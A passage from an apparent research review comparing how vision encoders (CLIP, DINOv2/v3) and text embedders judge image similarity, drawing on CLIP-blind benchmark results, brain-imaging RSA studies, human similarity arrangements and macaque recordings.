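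Because VisDiff's proposals come from captions, it may miss attributes that captions tend to leave out. These attributes are the most likely to produce outlier pairs of the first kind, and people would have to identify them by looking at the photographs.

### Readable content and heavily weighted content

A model can encode what two photographs share even if the cosine between them is low, and how they differ even if it is high. The small network that Lampinen and colleagues trained computed a feature but gave it little variance, and such a feature may have little effect on the cosine.

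Suppose half the dogs in a collection of photographs face left and half face right. The first number of each embedding is 1 if the dog faces left and −1 if it faces right. The remaining numbers describe everything else, and their squares sum to 99. A classifier that uses only the sign of the first number correctly identifies which way the dog faces in every photograph.

If the embeddings average to zero, the average squared distance between two photographs is 2 × 100 = 200. The first number contributes 4 to that distance when the dogs face opposite ways and 0 otherwise, or 2 on average. So the way a dog faces can be read perfectly from the first number, even though that number accounts for only 1% of the average squared distance.

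Now compare two photographs that match in everything except the dog's direction. Their cosine is

$$\frac{99-1}{99+1}=0.98$$

In a second model, the first number is 6 or −6 and everything else is the same. The cosine between the same two photographs is then (99 − 36)/(99 + 36), or about 0.47. The pair is an extreme outlier because the photographs are nearly identical in one model and only moderately similar in the other, although both models encode the direction without error.

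Shared content can be just as hard to detect from a cosine. Suppose the embedding of every bird photograph has norm 10 and a 1 in the same coordinate. The shared category then adds only 0.01 to the cosine between two birds, and differences in setting and pose could easily bring the total down to −0.06. The cosine between the COCO birds is therefore no evidence that DINOv3 fails to represent both as birds.

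Researchers can investigate that question with a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect birds from DINOv3's embeddings of some photographs and tested on others. If the probe succeeds, the embeddings encode the category, but if it fails, the category may be absent or may need a more complex classifier to detect.

A probe tests only the attributes that someone thought of. *un2CLIP* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find others. An image generator produces several pictures from CLIP's embedding of a photograph, and CLIP seems to have dropped the details that differ from the original. But the generator may also ignore a faint signal in the embedding. In the example with the dogs, it could plausibly draw dogs facing the wrong way even though the first number always gives the right answer.

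### Pairs that CLIP finds similar and DINOv2 does not

Researchers have tested how larger systems behave on one set of outlier pairs. These pairs come from comparing two image encoders, CLIP and DINOv2, rather than an image encoder and a language model that sees only captions. But CLIP, unlike DINOv2, learned from captions, so the comparison may show how learning from captions affects the similarities an image encoder finds between images.

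The idea came from work on text. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) looked for "erroneous agreement", where CLIP gives similar embeddings to two captions that describe different images. It found 2.1 million such pairs among COCO's 617,000 captions. That is only about one in 90,000 possible pairs, but the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the collection's size.

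In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to photographs from ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics. They kept pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2, and called them CLIP-blind pairs. They wrote 300 questions about the visual differences within 150 of these pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right. They then put the questions to multimodal models, many of which use CLIP as their image encoder.

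A model got credit for a pair only if it answered correctly for both photographs, so guessing would give 25%. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. In late 2023, only GPT-4V and Gemini scored above 25%, and GPT-4V was more than 50 points below people. A model that can't tell the two photographs apart would likely score below chance, because answering "left" for both gets half the questions right but no pairs.

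GPT-4 sorted the questions into nine visual patterns:

- orientation and direction
- presence of specific features
- state and condition
- quantity and count
- position and relation to other objects
- colour and appearance
- structure and physical characteristics
- text in the image
- viewpoint and perspective

Ordinary captions probably leave out many of these, especially direction and viewpoint, so training on captions would do little to make CLIP weigh them heavily. But GPT-4 worked from the written questions, not the photographs, so the list reflects the differences that Tong and colleagues noticed and could put into words.

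They also tested ten CLIP-type encoders on matching photographs to short descriptions, with 15 pairs for each pattern. They concluded that larger models and more data helped with only two patterns, colour and state. Fifteen pairs per pattern are too few to support that conclusion. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) notes that a single pair changes a score by 6.67 points and advises against interpreting the patterns individually. The low-resolution and high-resolution versions of the same CLIP model got 8 and 3 of the 15 colour pairs right. They had also selected pairs that targeted the original CLIP's weaknesses, which gave the newer encoders an advantage over it.

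The patterns that were hard for CLIP also tended to be hard for LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two multimodal models that use CLIP's encoder. The correlation was above 0.7. With nine patterns, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.7 is about 0.07 to 0.93, so a link is likely but its strength is very uncertain.

### How newer models answer the same questions

Models no longer score as low on the CLIP-blind questions as they did in 2023. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (February 2026) gives scores for five later models on these questions and on BabyVision, a newer test of basic visual skills.

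| Model | CLIP-blind questions | BabyVision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.0% | 49.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.0% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 84.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.0% | 34.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 14.2% |

These scores are probably per question, not per pair, since 87.0% of 300 questions is 261, while 87.0% of 150 pairs is 130.5. Chance would then be about 50%, and the human score of 95.7% would be the right comparison. With 39 wrong answers, Kimi K2.5 would have between 74% and 87% of the pairs right, still far above the 2023 models.

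Kimi K2.5's image encoder started as SigLIP, a model of the same type as CLIP, and was then trained further by generating captions. So a system whose encoder began with CLIP-style training can answer most of these questions.

The BabyVision scores show that models had not solved basic vision. In *BabyVision* (2026), 16 adults answered all 388 questions and got 95% of the maze questions right, while the best model got 30%. The models may also have been trained on the types of question in the older test, which has been public since 2024.

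### Whether the details were missing from CLIP

Two images can have nearly the same CLIP embedding even when the encoder has captured the difference between them. In the dog example, the direction was still perfectly readable at a cosine of 0.98. Tong and colleagues reason that if two visibly different photographs have nearly the same embedding, at least one of them probably has an ambiguous encoding, but this doesn't follow. The name "CLIP-blind" also suggests that the encoder never captured the differences, which a high cosine alone doesn't show.

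High similarity may even be reasonable. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) argues that two images with opposite labels can share enough other concepts to justify a high cosine. For example, two photographs of the same breed of dog on the same kind of lawn are alike in most respects, even if the dogs face opposite ways.

Li, Koh and Du (2024) tested the question directly in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* by comparing CLIP with three multimodal models that use its image encoder unchanged. CLIP had to match photographs to captions by cosine similarity, and the other models had to say whether a caption fitted the photograph. The table shows how often each system got both halves of a pair right, on the CLIP-blind pairs and on a set where one object stands to the left or right of another.

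| System | CLIP-blind pairs | Left or right |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 14.0% | 1.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 36.0% | 93.2% |
| Phi-3-V-3.8B | 30.7% | 95.1% |
| LLaMA-3-V-8B | 50.0% | 96.1% |
| Chance | 25.0% | 25.0% |

The encoder was the same throughout, so its output must have contained the positions of the objects, even though CLIP's cosine similarity did not reflect them. Training CLIP further on LLaVA's data, with captions that swapped left and right, did not help. The results for the CLIP-blind pairs are less clear. Even the best of the three models failed on half of them, so the encoder may have lost some details of those images.

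The multimodal models also had the advantage of receiving separate embeddings for all 576 patches, whereas CLIP's cosine uses only the class token. Li, Koh and Du retrained LLaVA-1.5 both ways, and it scored 68.9% on left and right with the patch embeddings but 8.7% with the class token alone. When a dissimilarity matrix is built from one embedding per image, that embedding can therefore lack a detail that is present in the encoder's patches, or at least make it much harder to extract.

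The single embedding does retain some details. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) used scenes with many green spheres and red cubes, and added one red sphere to some of the scenes. Both the colour and the shape were common, so only their combination distinguished the red sphere from the other objects. A linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings detected it with over 80% accuracy in scenes with up to 35 objects. CLIP is poor at matching images to captions that depend on such combinations, so a classifier can read this information from the image embedding even though it has little influence on the match.

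### What happens when researchers change the similarities

If light weighting is the problem, giving the neglected details more weight should help. Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models*, trained CLIP's image encoder further so that its similarities between images would match DINOv2's. They minimised

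$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(k_1(x,y)-k_2(x,y)\right)^2\right]$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the similarities of images $x$ and $y$ in CLIP and DINOv2. This is close to the squared cosine gap, with a different measure of similarity. A second term kept each embedding near its original position, so that CLIP's text encoder would still work with it.

They then trained linear classifiers on the embeddings before and after. For one of the larger CLIP encoders, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 49.7% at counting objects and from 23.0% to 30.8% at judging distance. The smallest encoder hardly changed on either task. The gains show that a feature's weight affects its readability in practice. Unlike the invented dog example, real embeddings contain other variation that can hide a faint feature, so a feature with more weight is easier for a classifier to find.

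Tong and colleagues instead mixed DINOv2's features into LLaVA's input. LLaVA got 5.5% of the CLIP-blind pairs right with CLIP alone, 18.7% with a mix that was three quarters DINOv2, and 13.4% with DINOv2 alone. It also became worse at following instructions. Alternating the two encoders' patches avoided that decline and gave 16.7%. But all these scores are below chance. For the stronger LLaVA-1.5, alternating patches raised the score only from 24.7% to 28.0%, or five pairs. The pairs were chosen partly because DINOv2 separates them, so CLIP's failure to do so can't have been the only obstacle.

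A more precise intervention changes individual features. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to separate the activity in a late CLIP layer into concepts, then switches some of them off while a multimodal model answers a question about a CLIP-blind photograph. In one case, it took two rounds to remove everything related to sitting. If the answer changes when a concept is switched off, the model was using that concept, which neither cosine similarity nor a probe can show.

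Gideoni and colleagues looked for a broader link between similarity and behaviour by training 37 LLaVA models that differed only in the image encoder. They used the neighbour score to measure how well each encoder agreed with the language model. Models whose encoders had higher agreement tended to do better on the CLIP-blind questions and on three other tests where multimodal models often fail. On two tests of visual reasoning, the correlation was close to zero.

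This fits their view that poor agreement causes such failures, but they acknowledge they have not shown that better agreement would fix them. Encoders such as CLIP and SigLIP learned from captions, which could improve both their agreement with a language model and their usefulness to LLaVA. Of the 37 encoders, 26 were standard models trained further, many for narrow tasks such as detecting watermarks or estimating a person's age. That training may have damaged their general vision, which would lower both scores without either one causing the other.

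## Human judgements and brain responses as a third measure

When a vision model and a language model disagree about how similar two photographs are, their similarity scores don't show which model is closer to what the photographs mean. DINOv3 puts the two city scenes together and the two birds apart, and the text embedder does the reverse. Calling either pattern "semantic" requires a standard from outside both models. Researchers have used two: how similar people judge photographs to be, and how similar the brain responses to those photographs are.

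Human judgements and brain responses have biases too. People can sort photographs by colour if asked, and visual areas of the brain respond to the layout of a scene as well as to what it contains. Still, both measures can show whether the similarities a model encodes between images match anything that matters to people.

### The Natural Scenes Dataset

Most of the evidence comes from the Natural Scenes Dataset, a collection of brain scans of eight people looking at COCO photographs. Each person saw 9,000 to 10,000 photographs over 30 to 40 sessions. A photograph stayed on the screen for three seconds, and the person had to say whether it had appeared before. The plan was to show each person 1,000 shared photographs and up to 9,000 that no one else saw, three times each, which makes 73,000 different photographs in total. Some people didn't finish, so all eight saw only 906 of the shared photographs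 at least once, and only 515 all three times.

The people in the scanner never saw the photographs' captions. The photographs come from COCO's 80 object categories (*Inter-individual and inter-site neural code conversion without shared stimuli*). Scenes with nameable objects are easier to caption than textures or odd shadows, so this choice of images probably helps the language models.

The same eight people also arranged 100 of the photographs by similarity. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (Simkova, Doerig and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a task works. A person drags pictures into a circle on a screen and places similar ones close together. The distances on the screen give a first dissimilarity matrix with 4,950 entries. The software then brings back smaller groups of the pictures with the weakest evidence so far and combines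 the new distances with the old ones. The task ends when every pair has enough evidence or after 45 minutes.

Rating every pair of 100 pictures separately would take nearly seven hours at five seconds a pair. The repeated arrangements also correct for the flatness of the screen. No more than three pictures can all be equally far apart on a flat surface, so a single arrangement of all 100 distorts many of the distances between them.

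### Caption embeddings and brain responses

Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025), in *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, used RSA to compare caption embeddings with brain responses to the photographs. They embedded all five captions of each photograph with MPNet, a text embedder, and averaged the embeddings. For each person, they drew 100 photographs at random and correlated the distances between caption embeddings with the distances between brain responses. They repeated this with new photographs until they had used every photograph that person had seen three times. Caption embeddings matched brain activity across much of higher visual cortex, the areas that process visual input after the first stages.

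They then gave MPNet less information, to find out what the match depended on.

| Input to MPNet | Match with brain responses, compared with full captions |
|---|---|
| Names of the object categories in the photograph | Lower in all four regions tested |
| The captions' nouns only | Lower except in early visual cortex |
| The captions' verbs only | Lower in all four regions |
| Each word embedded separately, then averaged | Lower in all four regions |
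| Whole captions with the words scrambled | About the same |

The match therefore involves more than a list of objects. MPNet does better when it processes the words together, but their order hardly matters to it, since embeddings of scrambled and original captions had a correlation of 0.91. (Scrambling did more damage in the tests by He and colleagues, which used next-word predictors.)

Researchers disagree about how much the extra words add. Lad and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Conwell and others in which a language model's predictions of brain activity depended almost entirely on nouns. The two results may be compatible, because full captions can have a statistically significant but small advantage over nouns alone.

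MPNet also differs from an ordinary text-only model because its developers had trained it to give similar embeddings to different captions of the same COCO photograph. The model never saw the photographs, but the grouping of their captions carries some information about what people notice in COCO scenes. Several other text embedders performed about as well, but Doerig and colleagues took them from the same software library, and they may have had similar training.

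In the second half of the study, Doerig and colleagues trained a ten-layer vision network to predict the MPNet embedding of a photograph's captions from its pixels, using about 48,000 COCO photographs that none of the scanned participants had seen. They trained an otherwise identical network to name the object categories instead. The caption-trained network matched responses in higher visual areas better. Object categories could be decoded from it about as well as from the category-trained network, but caption embeddings could be decoded less well from the category-trained network.

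Doerig and colleagues also compared the caption-trained network with 13 other models, each trained on more than a million images. It matched brain responses significantly better than all 13 in two of three broad brain regions, and better than 12 of them in the third. That is impressive for a network with such a small training set, although only two of the 13 were self-supervised and neither was a DINO model.

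The caption-trained network also matched the brain better than the caption embeddings it was trained to reproduce. Doerig and colleagues suggest that the network kept visual information, such as the positions of objects, that the captions didn't mention. If so, higher visual cortex represents some of what captions leave out.

### Six kinds of caption and five language models

Bavaresco and colleagues tested how much such results depend on the captions and on the model that embeds them. They used the set of 906 photographs with six kinds of caption. One kind was human, with a single COCO caption per photograph, averaging 11 words. Five vision-language models wrote the other kinds, which averaged between 11 and 37 words. The team embedded the captions with BERT, the next-word predictors GPT-2 and Llama 3.1, and the text embedders Qwen3 Embedding and KaLM Embedding. For comparison, they took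 image features from two vision architectures, using separate versions of each trained by self-supervision, with category labels, and with CLIP's method.

The researchers studied three kinds of brain region, which respond most strongly to faces, bodies and places, and used two tests. The first fitted a linear model to predict each voxel's activity from the embeddings and checked it on photographs not used for fitting. The second was RSA. The table gives the estimated correlations for captions embedded with Qwen3 Embedding.

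| Region | Voxel prediction, COCO captions | Voxel prediction, best machine captions | RSA, COCO captions | RSA, best machine captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body-selective | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Face-selective | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Place-selective | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.14 | mostly lower than COCO |

Image features predicted single voxels slightly better than the best caption embeddings did, and the two performed equally well in RSA. But both fell far short of the noise ceiling and accounted for less than half of the explainable variance, so both are rather incomplete models of the brain, even where they perform equally well.

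COCO captions are weak partly because only one of the five captions for each image is used. When Bavaresco and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all five, voxel prediction rose to about the level of a single machine-written caption. They suspect that fluency matters as well as detail. Phi-4's captions are as short as the human ones but more fluent, and they predicted voxels slightly better. A study that uses one human caption per image therefore probably understates what a language model can get from text.

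The text embedders consistently outperformed BERT and the two next-word predictors. Some of that advantage may come from pooling, the way a model's lists of numbers for individual tokens are combined into one. Bavaresco and colleagues used only the last token's list for GPT-2 and Llama 3.1, but Huh and colleagues had found that the last token alone gave no strong signal when they compared language models with vision models. A fairer comparison would average the lists for all the tokens.

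### Places are different

The place-selective region behaved differently in RSA. When Qwen3 Embedding processed the captions, machine-written ones mostly matched this region less well than COCO captions did, and some correlations weren't significant for up to three of the eight people. In Qwen3 Embedding, the match with face- and body-selective regions peaked at layer 24 and then declined, while the match with the place-selective region stayed low until the late layers and peaked at layer 31. KaLM Embedding showed the same pattern.

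A language model's similarities thus vary by layer, so there is no single set to compare with a vision model's. At one layer they resemble those in brain areas that respond to people, and a few layers later those in an area that responds to places. Two researchers who choose different layers of the same model could find different outlier pairs, and both sets could match responses somewhere in the brain.

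Scene layout may set places apart. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization*, ran RSA on the same dataset with 17 vision models and 14 next-word predictors. The language models matched responses better than the vision models did in a region at the side of the brain that is selective for people and animals. Their match was near zero or negative in early visual cortex and in a lower region that represents scene layout. Text embedders had matched that lower region positively in earlier work, and Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla suggest that training on sentence similarity explains the difference.

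If this division holds for single image pairs, brain responses may match both models, each in different areas. The two city scenes may produce similar activity in areas that respond to layout, as in DINOv3, and less similar activity in areas that respond to people and vehicles in motion.

*Comparing brain, human, and machine perceptual similarity of visual images* (Chong, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) found a related difference with 100 photographs from another dataset. The similarities from 64 language models had an average correlation of 0.27 with those from late visual regions and 0.19 with those from early ones. For 573 vision models, both averages were about 0.18. However, the brain activity was predicted by a model rather than measured, and an average over 573 vision models gives little information about the best of them.

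### Asking people directly

Captions did even better at matching human judgements of similarity. Bavaresco and colleagues compared the captions' embeddings with how the scanned participants had arranged 100 photographs by similarity. Some machine-written captions, embedded with Qwen3 or KaLM, matched those arrangements better than any image features did, including those of DINOv2 and CLIP. The best combination of captions and embedding model came close to the lower bound of the noise ceiling, which means it predicted one person's arrangement nearly as well as the average of the other seven people's arrangements did.

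Two features of the test favour captions. First, there were 30 combinations of caption and language model but only six vision models, and Bavaresco and colleagues picked the best layer for each person on the same data they used for scoring. The best of many scores is partly luck. Second, an algorithm chose the 100 photographs to spread as widely as possible over the space of caption embeddings, so captions mention most of what distinguishes them. A hundred photographs of small birds on branches would be a much harder test for captions.

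Simkova and colleagues had 63 people judge the same 100 photographs by arranging them, and do the same with one-sentence captions of the photographs in a separate session at least a week earlier or later. The captions stayed hidden until the person pointed at them, which put an extra load on memory, so a third session hid the photographs in the same way. The study's 2025 preprint adds that the order of the tasks varied from person to person.

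Averaged over everyone, the distances between photographs and the distances between captions had a rank correlation of 0.781. Between one individual's photographs and another's captions, it averaged only 0.161. The two figures fit together, because averaging over 63 people removes most of what is peculiar to each. If $b$ is the average correlation between individuals across the two tasks and $w$ the average within one task, the correlation between the two group averages is roughly

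$$\frac{b}{\left(1+62\,w\right)/63}$$

With $b$ = 0.161, a result of 0.781 requires $w$ to be about 0.19. Two people who arrange the same photographs would then agree only a little more than one person who arranges photographs and another who arranges captions. This is only an estimate, but it suggests that replacing photographs with captions for one of the two people lowers their agreement by about a sixth.

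The two sets of judgements agreed significantly even in the first session alone, when nobody had done the other task, so people sorting the captions could not have been remembering the photographs. Caption judgements from that session also predicted the brain responses of the eight people in the scanner.

People agreed with each other more when judging photographs than when judging captions, so a sentence leaves more room for personal interpretation. Judgements of photographs fitted the caption-trained vision network better than they fitted MPNet's caption embeddings, whereas judgements of captions fitted both equally well. One would expect this if people judging the photographs used visual details that the captions omit. Each set of judgements also seemed to predict a little brain activity that the other didn't, but these differences were not statistically significant after correction for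 the number of brain locations tested.

Simkova and colleagues do not list the pairs that people judged similar as photographs but dissimilar as captions, though their data should contain them. Those pairs would be the human counterpart of outlier pairs.

### Naming what one sees

This evidence supports the caption proxy for similarities that people can put into words. Whether it supports more depends on what people do when they look at photographs. Someone arranging 100 pictures may well name what each one shows and sort by those names, putting animals in one place and kitchens in another. Caption embeddings would then match the arrangement even if they missed everything the person saw but didn't name. Conversely, someone sorting captions may picture the scenes and sort the mental images, as Simkova and colleagues acknowledge. Doerig and colleagues can't rule out that people in the scanner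 silently described the photographs to help them remember which ones they had seen.

Monkeys provide a check because they have no language. In *Monkey See, Model Knew*, Conwell, McMahon and colleagues (2025) showed 1,000 of the same photographs to six macaques with electrodes in their visual cortex. The researchers predicted the monkeys' brain responses from captions and from image features, and did the same for four of the people in the Natural Scenes Dataset.

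| Brain region | Vision models | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Human, higher visual cortex | 0.365 | 0.332 |
| Macaque, higher visual cortex | 0.441 | 0.338 |
| Human, early visual cortex | 0.335 | 0.178 |
| Macaque, early visual cortex (one animal) | 0.341 | 0.107 |

Captions predicted responses in higher visual cortex about equally well in humans and macaques, so silent naming isn't needed to explain the result in humans, though it could still contribute. Vision models had a larger lead over captions in macaques than in humans. The macaque scores in the table also cover only the first 150 milliseconds after a photograph appeared, while an MRI signal includes later activity, when naming could have an effect.

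The result supports using captions as a proxy, because they evidently carry information that a visual system extracts without words. But it also weakens the proxy, because a match with the brain is then poor evidence that a similarity is semantic, if "semantic" means more than regularities in how the world looks. The experiment doesn't address the arrangement task, where people have plenty of time to name things.

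Equal scores also don't mean that captions and images match the same part of the brain's response. Two models that each have an RSA score of 0.3 with a brain region could have any score from −0.82 to 1 with each other. Conwell and colleagues used macaque activity, the best vision model and the best language model to explain responses in human higher visual cortex. Of what they could explain, 47% was shared by all three, 18% was unique to the vision model and 15% was unique to the language model. Each kind of model therefore captures part of the human response that the other misses.

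### Whom do people side with on outlier pairs?

To find out, researchers would have to ask people about the pairs themselves. Li, Groos and Bent (2026) offer a suitable design in *Aligned Machine*. They showed people two pairs of items and asked which pair was more similar. This is easier than rating a pair on a scale, and comparing the answers with a model requires only the order of the model's cosines, so differences in scale between models don't matter. 115 people each made 25 choices about pairs of words, pairs of pictures, or pairs of a word and a picture. The 12 embedding models tested agreed only partly with people's choices.

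For outlier pairs, each question should ask people which of two pairs is more similar, with one pair from each kind of disagreement. For example, DINOv3 rates the city scenes as more similar than the birds, while the text embedder does the reverse, so either answer agrees with only one model. One group should see only the photographs and another only the captions, because comparing their answers helps to locate the cause of the disagreement.

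| People who see the photographs choose | People who read the captions choose | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | Cities | The text embedder weighs the captions differently from a human reader |
| Cities | Birds | The captions leave out what people use to compare the photographs |
| Birds | Birds | The vision model gives weight to something people ignore |
| Birds | Cities | Unclear; the wording of the captions may mislead readers |

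If people chose at random, 21 or more out of 30 would pick the same pair only about 4% of the time. But one question is little evidence about the models in general, so a study would need perhaps a hundred, with new photographs in each. People may answer "Which two scenes look more alike?" differently from "Which two show more similar things?", so asking both would show how much the results depend on the meaning of "similar". Researchers could make silent naming harder by showing the photographs briefly or having people repeat a nonsense syllable while they decide.

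Nobody seems to have asked people how similar two images are when a vision model and a text-only model disagree about them. Gideoni and colleagues report no human judgements of their COCO pairs. Li, Groos and Bent combined words at random instead of choosing pairs on which models disagree. Tong and colleagues asked people about particular details of CLIP-blind pairs, not how similar the photographs were. In the closest test of human preference, He and colleagues used images that people had preferred or rejected as illustrations of the same text. The preferred images agreed better with the text across all the pairs of vision and language models they tried, though people may prefer a picture for its quality as well as its content.

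The existing arrangements of 100 photographs could give a first answer without new participants. The strict rule for outliers selects pairs that are in the top 1% for similarity in one model and in the less similar half in the other. If the models agree as well as DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA do, only about two of the 4,950 pairs would qualify in each direction. Widening the top group to 10% would yield about 60. But the photographs were chosen to have widely varied captions, so few pairs nearly match in meaning. Pairs like the two birds, with almost identical captions and very different images, would be nearly absent, and researchers would have to collect new judgements for those.
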